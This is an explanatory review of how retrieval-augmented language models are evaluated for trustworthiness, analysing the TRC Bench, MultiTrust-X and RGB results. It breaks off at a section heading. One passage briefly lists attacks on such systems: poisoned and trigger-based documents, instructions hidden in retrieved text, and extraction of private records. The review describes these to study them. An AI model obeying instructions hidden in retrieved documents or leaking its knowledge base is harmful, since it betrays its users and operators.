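# Trustworthiness of retrieval-augmented language models: what evaluations cover and what they leave out

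## How retrieval-augmented systems work and what it means to trust them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives documents from an outside collection before it answers a question. Without retrieval, a model has only its parametric knowledge, which is stored in its weights during training. That knowledge ends at a certain date, contains nothing from a company's private files, and gives a reader no source to check. With retrieval, an operator can update the system by changing the documents, which costs far less than retraining the model. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting, educational chatbots and summaries of financial reports among the uses of RAG.

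Most research on the trustworthiness of these systems has covered text RAG, where the question, the documents and the answer are all text. But many of the documents people want answers from are not plain text, such as annual reports with charts, scanned contracts, and repair manuals that may show the crucial step in a diagram. Multimodal RAG allows images, page scans, audio or video in the question, the evidence or the answer, and processes them with components that text RAG does not have.

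### The text pipeline

Before anyone asks a question, the system converts files (PDFs, web pages, word-processor documents) into plain text and cuts the text into chunks, often a paragraph or a few hundred words each. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The model is trained to give passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. A database stores the chunks, which make up the knowledge base, along with their vectors.

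When a question arrives, the retriever embeds it too and compares its vector with the stored ones. The usual score is an inner product, $s(q,d_i)=\langle e_q,z_i\rangle$, where $e_q$ is the question's vector and $z_i$ is the vector of chunk $i$. If all vectors have length one, this equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The retriever returns the $K$ chunks with the highest scores, or every chunk above a threshold. Keyword methods can retrieve text without vectors. BM25, the standard one, ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

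The system then puts the retrieved chunks into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from them, and the generator writes the answer. Real systems often add stages. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, describe query rewriters, which rephrase a vague question before the search, and rerankers, which reorder the results with a more careful model. In agentic systems, the model decides when to search again. Ni and colleagues warn that errors compound across these stages. For example, when a document is split between a figure and the sentence that explains it, the figure gets an uninformative vector and the retriever misses it. The user sees a fluent answer with no indication of which stage failed.

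### Three ways to bring in images

A system with a shared embedding space follows the same outline as the text pipeline but replaces the embedding model with encoders that map different media into one space, so a written question can be matched to a photograph. CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, set the pattern. Its training pulls the vectors of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a current model that maps text, images, video and audio into one space, with vectors of up to 3,072 numbers. *Ask in Any Modality*, a survey by Abootorabi, Zobeiri and colleagues (2025), gives a general formulation in which the retriever keeps an item when its score passes a threshold specific to its medium. Separate thresholds matter because a written question often scores higher against text than against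 an equally relevant picture, so a single ranked list can place the pictures too low. The survey also reports that multimodal systems frequently rely too heavily on text, both when they retrieve and when they answer.

Images converted to text can be indexed with ordinary text vectors. Optical character recognition (OCR) transcribes scanned pages, a vision-language model describes photographs and charts, and the rest of the RAG pipeline works as it does for any other text. Operators can add this step to an existing system, and defenses built for text still run. But later stages cannot recover information lost in the conversion. Asenov, Goldwater and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Retrieval or Representation?* by holding the retriever fixed and changing only the transcription. A figure without a description is effectively missing from a text index. On figure-heavy pages, adding even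 coarse descriptions raised the share of questions with the right page among the top five results by up to 31.1 percentage points.

Whole-page retrieval skips transcription. The system renders each page as a picture, embeds the picture, and passes the best-scoring pages to a vision-language model, still as pictures. It depends on a shared space as well, since the question is usually text, but the stored unit is a complete page with its layout and typography. ColPali, a widely used retriever of this type, keeps one vector for every small patch of the page. For each token of the question it finds the best-matching patch, then adds up those best scores:

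$$s(q,d)=\sum_i \max_j \langle q_i,d_j\rangle$$

*Scaling Beyond Context* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains that such systems need retrieval because large document collections don't fit in a model's context window. At roughly 1,000 visual tokens a page, a 40,000-page benchmark comes to about 41 million tokens, while the models surveyed accept between 128,000 and a million. The paper also describes hybrids that score each page twice, once as an image and once through its OCR text, and take a weighted average: $\lambda s_{\text{img}}+(1-\lambda)s_{\text{text}}$.

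### One chart, two pipelines

Suppose an analyst asks how many percentage points a company's European operating margin fell between 2024 and 2025. The answer is on page 47 of the annual report, in a bar chart with one color per region. The European bars reach 14% and 11% but aren't labeled with those values, and the paragraph below the chart describes European margins only as having softened.

In the text pipeline, errors can start at extraction. OCR picks up the chart's title, years, legend and axis marks, but not the heights of the bars, because they aren't characters. A vision-language model asked to describe the chart might record a decline without its size, or misread the 2025 bar as 12%. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loss in a contract where a 90-day deadline was struck out and replaced with 60 days, and a daily penalty of $5,000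 was replaced with $2,000. OCR transcribed every character but dropped the strikethrough, so the extracted clause contained both deadlines and both penalties, and the language model attributed the conflict to drafting errors. Across documents whose styling carries meaning in this way, OCR accuracy was 82.9% and answer accuracy was about 53%.

Later stages add other risks. Chunking may separate the chart's title from a footnote that excludes restructuring costs. The retriever may rank the chief executive's letter, which discusses Europe at length, above a sparse string of axis labels. The generator doesn't receive the chart image. It can abstain, guess, or repeat the 12% from a faulty description, and nothing in the prompt would expose the mistake.

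The page-image pipeline passes the chart's bars to the generator, but it can fail in other ways. Last year's report probably has a page with almost the same layout, and a retriever that works from images may rank that page first. Low resolution can blur the footnote. The generator also has to match a bar's color to the legend and judge its height against the axis. *The Cost of Context* (2026) examines another failure, in which retrieved text overrides correct visual evidence. For example, an outdated number in a press release might displace the one in the chart.

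In experiments, the better pipeline depends on the type of document. *DISCO* (Benkirane, Asenov and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR followed by a language model with vision-language models that took the page image directly, counting how often the output contained the reference answer. Page images did slightly better on scanned forms and letters (90.8% against 87.6%) and on infographics (78.5% against 75.4%), while OCR did better on multi-page documents (56.2% against 49.8%). *DISCO* did not test retrieval, so these figures only measure how well the systems read documents they had already been given.

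Sun and colleagues found a much wider gap in favor of text. With the same OCR-based retrieval, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 73.5% of questions correctly from text and 52.9% from page images. When the retriever worked from a perfect transcription, text reached 89.8% and page images 54.0%. Their collection is deliberately hard, with very long receipts and very wide project charts, and newer models have replaced GPT-5, so the size of the gap may not hold for current systems.

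The experiment closest to the analyst's question is in *Comparison of Text-Based and Image-Based Retrieval in Modern Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025). Lumer, Cardenas and colleagues wrote 40 questions about one large company's earnings calls, each of which needed both a passage from the transcript and a slide. One version of the system searched GPT-5's descriptions of the slides. The other embedded the slides as images and gave those images to the generator. Of the five items each version returned for each question, 54% were relevant with images and 48% with descriptions. The image version also ranked the relevant items higher.

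The two versions also used different embedding models, a 2022 model for the descriptions and a 2025 model for the images, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from keeping the pictures. Results from Asenov and colleagues give reason to suspect that not all of it did, since on their benchmark better transcription alone let plain BM25 close much of its gap to image-based retrievers.

### Two lists of what trust requires

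A wrong margin is only one way such a system can fail the analyst. Zhou and colleagues divide trustworthiness into six dimensions:

- *Factuality* is the agreement of the answer with the facts. Retrieval complicates it, because the model has to weigh documents against its parametric knowledge and either may be out of date.
- *Robustness* is reliability under errors and attacks. The answer should survive irrelevant passages, a change in their order, a different level of detail, and outright misinformation.
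- *Fairness* means keeping bias low in retrieval as well as generation. A knowledge base built mostly from Western sources can skew answers before the generator adds anything.
- *Transparency* means that users can understand how the retriever chose its passages and how those passages shaped the answer.
- *Accountability* means that someone can trace a claim to its source, check that the source supports it, and work out whether an error began in the document, the retriever or the generator.
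- *Privacy* covers personal data. A system can violate it by repeating a confidential document, or by answering in a way that lets an outsider infer that the document is in the knowledge base.

Faithfulness, the agreement of an answer with the retrieved evidence, is not a separate dimension here, although accountability covers part of it. It differs from factuality because the evidence itself can be wrong. If the company misprinted its chart, the answer "three points" would be faithful to the chart but false.

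Ni and colleagues also name six dimensions, which they take from guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: reliability, privacy, safety, fairness, explainability and accountability. The two lists overlap heavily, but they can classify the same failure under different headings.

| What goes wrong | Zhou and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is false | Factuality | Reliability |
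| Irrelevant passages change the answer | Robustness | Reliability |
| An attacker plants a document | Robustness | Safety |
| The answer helps someone do harm | No dimension | Safety |
| The answer favors one group | Fairness | Fairness |
| Nobody can see how the answer came about | Transparency | Explainability |
| Nobody can trace a claim to its source | Accountability | Accountability |
| Private records leak | Privacy | Privacy |

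Only Ni and colleagues include safety in their list, by which they mean preventing and limiting harm, above all from malicious actors. One of their examples is a chatbot that exposes teenagers to dangerous suggestions. Zhou and colleagues mention safety when they describe trustworthiness in language models generally, but leave it out of their framework for RAG. Their framework therefore has no obvious place for an answer that is accurate and well sourced but dangerous.

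The list of trust dimensions an evaluation uses determines which problems it will miss. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), which covers multimodal models in general, tests truthfulness, robustness, safety, fairness and privacy, but has no separate heading for transparency or accountability.

### From text to other media

Abootorabi and colleagues cite Zhou and colleagues as having studied the trustworthiness of "unimodal" RAG (text RAG, in this comparison), but they write that making multimodal RAG more robust "remains an open challenge."

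It is easy to read too much into the survey's sentence. Many text systems score poorly on TRC Bench, the benchmark of Zhou and colleagues, which shows that a failure can be well studied and still unsolved. The sentence also compares trustworthiness as a whole for text systems with robustness alone for multimodal ones. The survey dates from 2025, and researchers have run relevant experiments since. It is still reasonable to suspect that findings about text may not transfer to multimodal systems, and this suspicion can be divided into three questions.

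1. *Does the failure recur?* A misspelled word that throws off a text retriever has no exact counterpart in a photograph. An image, on the other hand, can carry changes to its pixels that no reader would notice.
2. *Is it of similar size?* A fair answer needs the same questions, the same generator and the same information in both media. The earnings-call experiment shows how easily a second difference slips in.
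3. *Do the text remedies and measures still work?* A filter that looks for suspicious wording in retrieved passages cannot inspect words inside a photograph. If the system converts images to text first, the filter runs, but only on what the conversion preserved.

Remedies and measures belong together in the last question because a broken measure can make a useless remedy look effective.

### Basic measures

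*Precision* is the share of returned items that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant items that the retriever returns. If the knowledge base holds four relevant pages and the retriever returns five pages, three of them relevant, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4. *F1* combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$, which gives 0.67 here and falls sharply when either number is low. Researchers apply the same arithmetic to the citations in an answer, or to the words it shares with a reference answer. With page images, they need to choose carefully what to count, because a retriever can find the right page while the generator uses the wrong part of it. *ViDoRe V3* (2026), a benchmark of 26,000 pages and 3,099 queries, therefore marks the region of each page that holds the evidence.

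*Entailment* holds between a text and a claim when the claim must be true if the text is. "The margin was 14% in 2024 and 11% in 2025" entails that it fell by three points, and does not entail that energy prices were the cause. Classifiers can make this judgment automatically. Zhou and colleagues use one to measure how much of the necessary reasoning an answer $y$ contains, given a set $F$ of key facts:

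$$\text{Recall}=\frac{|\{f\in F: y \text{ entails } f\}|}{|F|}$$

A classifier of this sort needs both the source and the answer to be text. To check an answer against a bar chart, someone must first describe the chart in words, and the score then depends on that description.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the system does what the attacker wanted. When an attacker plants false items in a knowledge base to change answers, it helps to measure success at retrieval and at generation separately. If 90 of 100 planted items reach the prompt and 60 of those 90 produce the attacker's answer, the attack succeeds 90% of the time at retrieval, 67% at generation, and 60% overall. A better retriever would lower the first rate, and a generator less prone to repeating false text would lower the second. Rates from different studies may not be comparable, since some researchers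 count any wrong answer as a success and others count only the answer the attacker chose.

A *model judge* is a language model that scores another model's answers. In the earnings-call experiment, Lumer and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers on correctness, accuracy of numbers, missing information, unsupported additions, conciseness and clarity. The image version won 61% of these comparisons on average, ranging from 50% when GPT-5-mini wrote the answers to 82% when GPT-5 did. The judge had to pick a winner on every criterion, so a version could have a high win rate even if both answers were wrong. The average also gave clarity the same weight as accuracy of numbers.

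## A benchmark of text systems on six dimensions

Zhou and colleagues built TRC Bench (Trust-RAG Compass Benchmark) around their six dimensions of trustworthiness. Its questions, documents and answers are all text, so its results can serve as a baseline for later experiments with images. The May 2026 version covers 19 models. Eight are proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other 11 are open models from the Qwen3.5 and Ministral families, whose weights anyone can download. Five of the open models are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other six were trained further to follow instructions.

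### The six tasks

Each dimension has one task with 50 questions. Three of the tasks use HotpotQA, a public collection of questions that require facts from more than one document, such as the name of a film's director from one article and the director's birthplace from another.

| Dimension | Questions and documents | Instruction to the model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Questions from RGB, an earlier RAG benchmark, with documents that contain subtle errors about a time, place or event | Be accurate, beware of errors in the documents, and decline if they lack the answer | Share of answers that do not contain the planted false answer |
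| Robustness | HotpotQA questions with 3 documents, then with 10; two are relevant each time | Give only the answer | Change in F1 between the two conditions |
| Fairness | Sentences about gender from CrowS-Pairs, a collection of stereotypes, with biased documents | Say yes or no: do you agree with the sentence, based on the documents? | A percentage, discussed below |
| Transparency | HotpotQA questions with documents | Reason step by step and write the reasoning out | Share of the necessary facts that the output contains |
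| Accountability | HotpotQA questions with 10 documents, including the necessary ones | Use only the documents and cite them by number | F1 of the citations |
| Privacy | Questions about people's email addresses, with three emails from the Enron archive | Answer; the emails may help | Share of questions the model refuses |

The Enron archive is a public set of about 500,000 emails from senior managers at the collapsed energy company. Zhou and colleagues did not tell the models to protect anyone's privacy, to see which ones would refuse on their own.

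### Scores

The table below gives results for all eight proprietary models and five of the open ones.

| Model | Factuality | Privacy | Accountability | Transparency | Fairness | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-pro | 57.1 | 83.7 | 95.4 | 76.5 | 24.0 | +4.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0 | 80.0 | 96.4 | 70.2 | 18.0 | +0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 36.0 | 2.0 | 88.9 | 63.5 | 18.0 | +5.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 74.0 | 2.0 | 86.5 | 81.9 | 22.0 | +3.3% |
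| Gemini-3-flash | 50.0 | 0.0 | 91.1 | 81.2 | 22.5 | +1.3% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 34.0 | 0.0 | 78.7 | 86.3 | 20.0 | −7.3% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 95.9 | 89.6 | 16.0 | −3.2% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 95.2 | 87.3 | 26.0 | −0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 92.5 | 89.6 | 26.0 | −8.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.0 | 0.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 24.0 | −8.6% |
| Ministral3-8B-Instruct | 6.0 | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.6 | 20.0 | 0.0% |
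| Ministral3-3B-Instruct | 4.0 | 0.0 | 60.1 | 79.3 | 46.0 | −7.5% |
| Ministral3-8B-base | 0.0 | 2.0 | 11.4 | 29.3 | 18.0 | +2.6% |

The gap between proprietary and open models is widest on factuality. Gemini-3.1-pro avoided the planted false answer 74% of the time and Claude-Opus-4.6 72%. No open model avoided it more than 6% of the time, even though the prompt warned that the documents might be wrong.

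The proprietary models differed widely on privacy. GPT-5.4-pro refused 83.7% of the requests for an email address, and Gemini-3.1-pro refused 2%. The gap between open and proprietary models was much smaller on accountability and transparency. Qwen3.5-27B cited sources better than any of the three Gemini models and tied with Claude-Opus-4.6 for the highest transparency score. Nearly all the models scored low on fairness.

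An earlier version of the paper tested ten older models on tasks of the same design. GPT-4o scored 26% on factuality and 77.6 on accountability, compared with 56% and 96.4 for GPT-5.4. Open models also became far better at citing. Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 5.3 on accountability, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-9B scored 75.3. On factuality, however, the older Qwen model scored 14% and the newer one 4%. This difference of five questions could be due to chance, but it is no sign of progress. One possible explanation is that models that are better at using documents also follow false ones more closely.

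### What 50 questions can show

A score on 50 questions is an estimate of how a model would do on all questions of that kind. The usual 95% margin of error for a share $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score near 50%, this comes to 14 percentage points in either direction. For Gemini-3.1-pro's score of 74%, it is 12 points, which gives a plausible range of 62% to 86%. Gemini-3.1-pro succeeded on 37 questions and Claude-Opus-4.6 on 36, a difference too small to rank the two models.

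Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the general case for reporting such margins and noted that they were largely absent from question-and-answer evaluations of language models. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, a two-point gap often falls within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand items. The gap between 74% and 72% on TRC Bench is an example. If the two models answered separate samples of questions, each sample would need about 3,800 questions to bring the margin on that gap down to two points. With 50 questions, the margin is about 17 points. Even the gap between Gemini-3.1-pro and GPT-5.4-pro, which scored 57.1%, falls just inside the margin.

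Since all the models answered the same questions, comparing them question by question could detect smaller gaps. If one model succeeded on 12 questions where the other failed, and the reverse never happened, that would be good evidence of a real difference, even though their overall scores would be only 24 points apart. A one-question lead would still be too small to be good evidence. Models can also answer the same question differently on different runs, and *evalci* notes that a model's score may vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

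Scores near zero need a different formula for the margin of error. The usual one relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages over many observations follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that this formula usually produces error bars that are far too small on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. When a model scores 0 out of 50, as happens in TRC Bench, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives a range from 0% to about 7%. For the best open model's 6% on factuality, it gives about 2% to 16%.

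That range still doesn't overlap with the one for Claude-Sonnet-4.6, the weakest proprietary model on factuality, whose 30% could plausibly be anything from 19% to 44%. So the gap between open and proprietary models on this task is real. The gap between GPT-5.4-pro and Gemini-3.1-pro on privacy is also far too large to be chance. But the eight proprietary models' fairness scores, from 16% to 26%, are too close to rank the models reliably. Zhou and colleagues also report that instruction-trained open models did worse on privacy than base models, falling to 0%, but the base models scored between 0% and 6%, or at most three refusals each.

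A few scores are impossible on a 50-question test, where every percentage would be an even whole number. GPT-5.4-pro has 57.1% and 83.7%, which correspond to 28 and 41 out of 49, and Gemini-3-flash has 22.5% on fairness, which corresponds to 9 out of 40. Some answers were probably missing or couldn't be scored. One missing answer hardly matters, but ten could change a score considerably if the model tended not to answer on particular kinds of sentence.

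Larger samples would narrow these ranges but would not settle what the scores mean. Examining which behaviors earn a high score on each task helps with that.

### Refusals that count as success

On factuality, a model succeeds whenever its answer doesn't contain the planted falsehood. It can therefore succeed in at least three ways: by giving the correct answer from its parametric knowledge, by declining to answer, or by giving some other wrong answer. If a document says that a tournament held in Lisbon took place in Madrid, the answers "Lisbon," "I can't tell from these documents" and "Rome" would all earn the same credit.

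Declining to answer is often sensible here, and the prompt permits it, but an operator needs to know how often a system does this. A system that answers 74% of questions correctly despite false documents gets the same published score as one that answers 20% correctly and abstains on 54%.

The rule may also penalize good answers. If the scoring only looks for the planted words, the reply "The document says Madrid, but the tournament was in Lisbon" fails because it contains "Madrid", although it is more useful than "Lisbon" alone because it identifies the bad source. How much this lowered the scores depends on how often models explained the error. The open models' results near zero may partly reflect their style of answering, though that is unlikely to explain all of them.

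The privacy score is also based on refusals, regardless of who is asking or why. In many organizations, looking up a colleague's work address is an ordinary request, and an assistant that refused it 84% of the time would be of little use for finding addresses. The same refusal might be right if a stranger asked for a private address. TRC Bench doesn't specify who the user is or include a matching set of legitimate requests, so it can't show whether a model can distinguish legitimate requests from inappropriate ones. Gemini-3.1-pro's 2% refusal rate shows that it almost always answers such questions, but not that it would disclose medical records or passwords.

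The Enron emails are public, so a model may have seen the addresses during training, and refusing to reveal them protects little. The system also retrieves only three emails for each question. When none of them contains the address, a model may respond that it can't answer. If the scoring counts this response as a refusal, it treats a failed search as privacy protection.

A model that refused every question would score 100% on both factuality and privacy. It would also lose nothing on robustness, since its F1 would be zero with either three or ten documents. Only the transparency and accountability scores would clearly show the problem.

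### Which way the fairness scale runs

Zhou and colleagues describe the fairness task but do not define the percentage it produces. It could be the share of stereotyped sentences that a model endorses or the share that it rejects. Claude-Opus-4.6, which scored 16%, would be one of the fairest models under the first definition and one of the least fair under the second.

Their discussion suggests the second reading, in which the score is the share of biased sentences that a model declined to endorse. They call fairness a common weakness of open and proprietary models, which would be odd if the models had endorsed only a fifth of the stereotypes. In the earlier version, they also wrote that a model scoring 24 outshone one scoring 8, so higher is better. On this reading, Claude-Opus-4.6 agreed with about 84% of the biased sentences.

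The wording of the question makes this result less alarming. The model has to say whether it agrees with a sentence *based on the provided references*, which deliberately include biased information. Suppose a document claims that women are bad drivers and the sentence repeats the claim. "Yes" might mean that the model is biased, or only that the document supports the sentence. Sticking closely to the references will therefore give a model a high score on accountability and a low one on fairness.

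This may explain the strange ranking. Ministral3-3B-Instruct, one of the smallest models in the study, has the highest fairness score, 46%. The open models average 26.5% on fairness and the proprietary ones 20.8%, though the proprietary models do better on most other dimensions. A small model that often ignores the documents could score higher without being any less biased. A better test would have the model give both its own view and what the documents support, and would include a condition with neutral documents. It would also cover more than gender, as studies of bias after retrieval do.

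### Robust but wrong

The robustness task always includes two relevant documents, along with one irrelevant document in the easier condition and eight in the harder one. The headline score is the change in F1 from the easier condition to the harder one, so it measures how much the extra irrelevant documents hurt performance, not how well the model answers.

A model whose F1 falls from 80 to 74 loses 7.5% of its initial score, and one whose F1 stays at 20 loses nothing, but most people would still choose the first. Ministral3-8B-base may be like the second. Its robustness score of +2.6% is better than that of Claude-Opus-4.6, but it has the lowest scores of all 19 models on the two other HotpotQA tasks.

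Zhou and colleagues chart the F1 scores for the two conditions separately, and they rely on this chart when they conclude that training models to follow instructions makes them more robust. The headline numbers only partly support this conclusion. Both Qwen base models lost more than their instruction-trained versions did. But in the Ministral family, the 3B and 8B base models scored better than the trained versions, and only the 14B model improved with training.

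Sampling error also matters here. Each question contributes one-fiftieth of the average, so one answer changing from fully right to fully wrong lowers F1 by two points. The proprietary models' scores change by between −7.3% and +5.4%, which a handful of questions could produce. The gains are the clearest hint of noise, since there is no obvious reason why seven more irrelevant documents should help a model. The safest conclusion is that strong models cope with this amount of irrelevant text when both necessary documents are certain to be present.

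### Reasoning steps and citations

For the transparency task, GPT-4 helps the researchers write a list of key facts for each question. Each fact has to be a necessary step toward the answer, and no two may overlap. A program splits the model's output $y$ into separate statements, and an entailment classifier called TRUE compares them with the list. Recall, the number in the results table, is the share of key facts that the output entails. If $F$ is the set of key facts and $S$ the set of statements, the other two measures are:

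$$\text{Precision}=\frac{|\{s\in S: \text{some } f\in F \text{ entails } s\}|}{|S|}$$

$$\text{Fact density}=\frac{|\{f\in F: y \text{ entails } f\}|}{|S|}$$

Precision measures how many statements belong to the necessary steps. Fact density is low when a model uses many statements to cover a few facts.

Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The key facts are that Maria Lund directed the film and that Lund was born in Oslo. A model writes five statements: Lund directed the film, Lund was born in Oslo, the film came out in 1994, it won a prize, and therefore the film's director was born in Oslo. Recall is 2/2, while precision and fact density are both 2/5.

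This reasoning is sound, but its precision is low for two reasons. The release date and the prize may be true and may appear in the documents, but they aren't on the list, so the formula counts them as if they were invented. The conclusion follows from the two key facts together, but the formula checks one fact at a time, and neither entails the conclusion alone. Precision therefore penalizes the step that combines the evidence, unless the list includes the conclusion itself.

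Recall has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by writing more. Zhou and colleagues found that some models with high recall were verbose and had low precision or density. GPT-5.4-mini has a recall of 63.5, below the 77.3 of the much weaker Qwen3.5-4B-base, possibly because its answers are short and skip obvious steps. Neither precision nor recall measures whether the written steps caused the answer. A model may know the director's birthplace from training, answer from memory, and then write out reasoning that matches the documents.

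The simpler accountability task compares the documents a model cites with those the question requires, and combines precision and recall into F1. Four proprietary models scored above 95, so they are clearly good at picking two relevant documents out of ten when told to cite. But a model can name the right documents and still misstate what they say, or attach the citation to the wrong sentence. The task also gives no credit for noticing that a source is unreliable.

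### Attacks, agents and the missing retriever

The survey in Zhou and colleagues' paper covers far more than the paper's benchmark tests. It describes four groups of attacks on RAG. Attackers can plant documents that the retriever will rank highly, plant documents that stay harmless until a query contains a secret trigger, hide instructions inside a retrieved document, or exploit the structure of the system, for example by filling the top results with documents that prevent any answer. The closest task in TRC Bench is the factuality task, but there the researchers give the false documents directly to the model, whereas an attacker would first have to get them retrieved.

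The same difference appears in the other dimensions. The robustness task tests only one condition from the survey's definition of robustness, irrelevant passages, and the factuality task touches on another, misinformation. Neither task varies the order of the documents or their level of detail. Order may matter a good deal, since one study in the survey found that answers could change when researchers kept the right document in first place and shuffled the rest.

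The survey reviews two kinds of privacy attack: extraction, which tries to make a system reproduce its private documents, and membership inference, which reveals whether a particular item is in the knowledge base. The benchmark tests privacy only with direct, polite questions, so a model could refuse all of them and still reveal private documents under an extraction attack.

The survey also discusses agentic systems at length and calls for tests that examine each step of an agent's search. But TRC Bench gives a model one set of documents and scores one answer.

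Only the privacy task has a named retriever, the keyword method BM25. In the other tasks, the researchers control which documents the model sees, so failed searches don't distort comparisons between models. But this means TRC Bench tests generators. A company that combined Claude-Opus-4.6 with a poor retriever couldn't count on the model's accountability score of 95.9, because in that task the necessary documents are always in the prompt.

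A multimodal version of the benchmark would be fairly easy to build. All six scores depend on the written answer and a text label, such as a list of key facts or a document number, so the scorer doesn't need to read the documents. Researchers could therefore render the same documents as page images, keep the questions and scoring, and compare the results. This comparison would directly test whether the generator's performance transfers from text to page images, but Zhou and colleagues did not run it.

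### A benchmark with images and no retrieval

MultiTrust-X, the benchmark in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, is a broad test of trustworthiness for vision-language models. It covers 30 models, seven of them proprietary, on 32 tasks with 28 datasets. *MultiTrust* (2024) describes the original version, which covered 21 models. Neither version tests RAG, and the 32 tasks include no retriever or knowledge base. *MultiTrust* mentions retrieval-augmented generation only in its discussion of possible remedies, as a technique from text models that might make multimodal models more trustworthy.

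Some tasks give the model evidence. In one, the model answers a factual question with a helpful picture beside it, and in another the picture is misleading. These resemble good and polluted visual evidence in a RAG system. Open models were generally more vulnerable to misleading images than proprietary ones, a difference in the same direction as in TRC Bench's factuality results. But the researchers chose each picture and attached it to the question, so these tasks don't test whether a system retrieves the right evidence, or whether a model can choose among several retrieved items or reconcile them.

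The task most similar to retrieved context is a privacy task with 100 text samples. Each prompt contains several people's passwords, addresses or other personal data, a statement that the information is private, and a request for one person's entry. This is much like a RAG prompt containing confidential records from a retriever. The researchers ran each sample as text alone and then with images. Some images were irrelevant (random noise, blocks of color or ordinary photographs), and others showed the type of information requested or repeated the private data.

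| Model | Refusals, text only | With irrelevant images | With relevant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 38% | 28% | 13% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 51% | 26% | 1.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | 100% | 67% | 24% |

For these three models, even a meaningless image weakened an instruction to keep text private. Since the question and the model stayed the same, the image must account for most of the difference. However, Claude 3 refused nearly every request in all conditions, and GPT-4-Vision's refusals rose from 59% with text alone to over 90% with irrelevant images. All of these models are now old, but the experiment shows that adding an image to a prompt can change a privacy result for text. TRC Bench cannot detect such a change.

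A second privacy task uses 195 pictures from social media that contain personal details, such as an address written on a cake, and asks the model to read them out. Its scoring improves on TRC Bench by checking whether the model's answers are correct as well as counting refusals. GPT-4-Vision refused 71% of the requests and gave correct private data in 77% of the remaining cases, so it leaked data for about 22% of the pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B never refused, but it read text so poorly that it leaked data for only 19%. The two models' refusal rates therefore differ by 71 percentage points, but their leakage rates differ by only about 3. As a weak model gets better at reading text, it will leak more unless it also refuses more often.

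Gemini-Pro refused 1% of these requests, while Claude 3 refused 98%. Two years later, Gemini-3.1-pro refused 2% of the requests in TRC Bench. The tasks differ too much to compare directly, but the results suggest that refusal rates may depend more on a developer's policy on personal data than on whether the data is text or an image.

MultiTrust-X also shows that training a model on refusals can raise its overall score while lowering its truthfulness scores. It tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard, a set of about 2,000 safety examples consisting mainly of refusals. The model's average across the whole benchmark rose from 48 to 67. But it often began with an apology even when the task was only to identify risks in a picture, and its truthfulness scores fell from 54 to 48 on basic perception and reasoning and from 48 to 39 on resistance to misleading input.

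## Irrelevant and misleading evidence

Retrievers often return passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, and sometimes passages that give a false one. TRC Bench has one task for each problem. Its false-evidence task takes its questions from RGB, which Chen, Lin and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2023). RGB's original scores are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use its tests, as in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026).

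### Four tests from 2023

Chen and colleagues based most of RGB's questions on recent news, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Half the questions are in English and half in Chinese, and each comes with five passages from a web search. A passage counts as noise if it is relevant to the question but lacks the answer. A report on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature, for example, would be noise for a question about the 2022 prize.

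- The *noise* test mixes useful passages with noisy ones, up to four out of five.
- The *refusal* test supplies only noise, and the model should say that it can't answer.
- The *integration* test asks questions that need several passages, such as who won the most valuable player award at two different Super Bowls.
- The *false-document* test uses questions that a model can already answer, and replaces the right answer in the documents with a wrong one. The prompt warns that the documents may contain errors.

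ChatGPT did best of the six models on the noise test. In English, it answered 96% of questions correctly without noise and 76% when four of the five passages were noise. Many of the models' errors came from confusing similar things. Asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, ChatGLM2-6B, a small Chinese model, gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion, instead of the total of $18.76 billion. It also called Apple's headset "Apple Reality Pro", a name rumored before the launch, although another passage had the real name.

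The models did worse on the other tests. Even without noise, no model got more than 60% of the English integration questions right, or 67% of the Chinese ones. On the false-document test in English, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 89% without documents to 9% with them, and it pointed out the error in only 8% of cases.

No model refused more than 45% of the time when given only noise. The prompt told models exactly how to word a refusal, and ChatGPT used that wording for 25% of the English questions. Its refusal rate rose to 45% when a model judge also counted other wordings. Searching for a fixed phrase can therefore miss almost half of a model's refusals.

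### On-topic distractors and false answers

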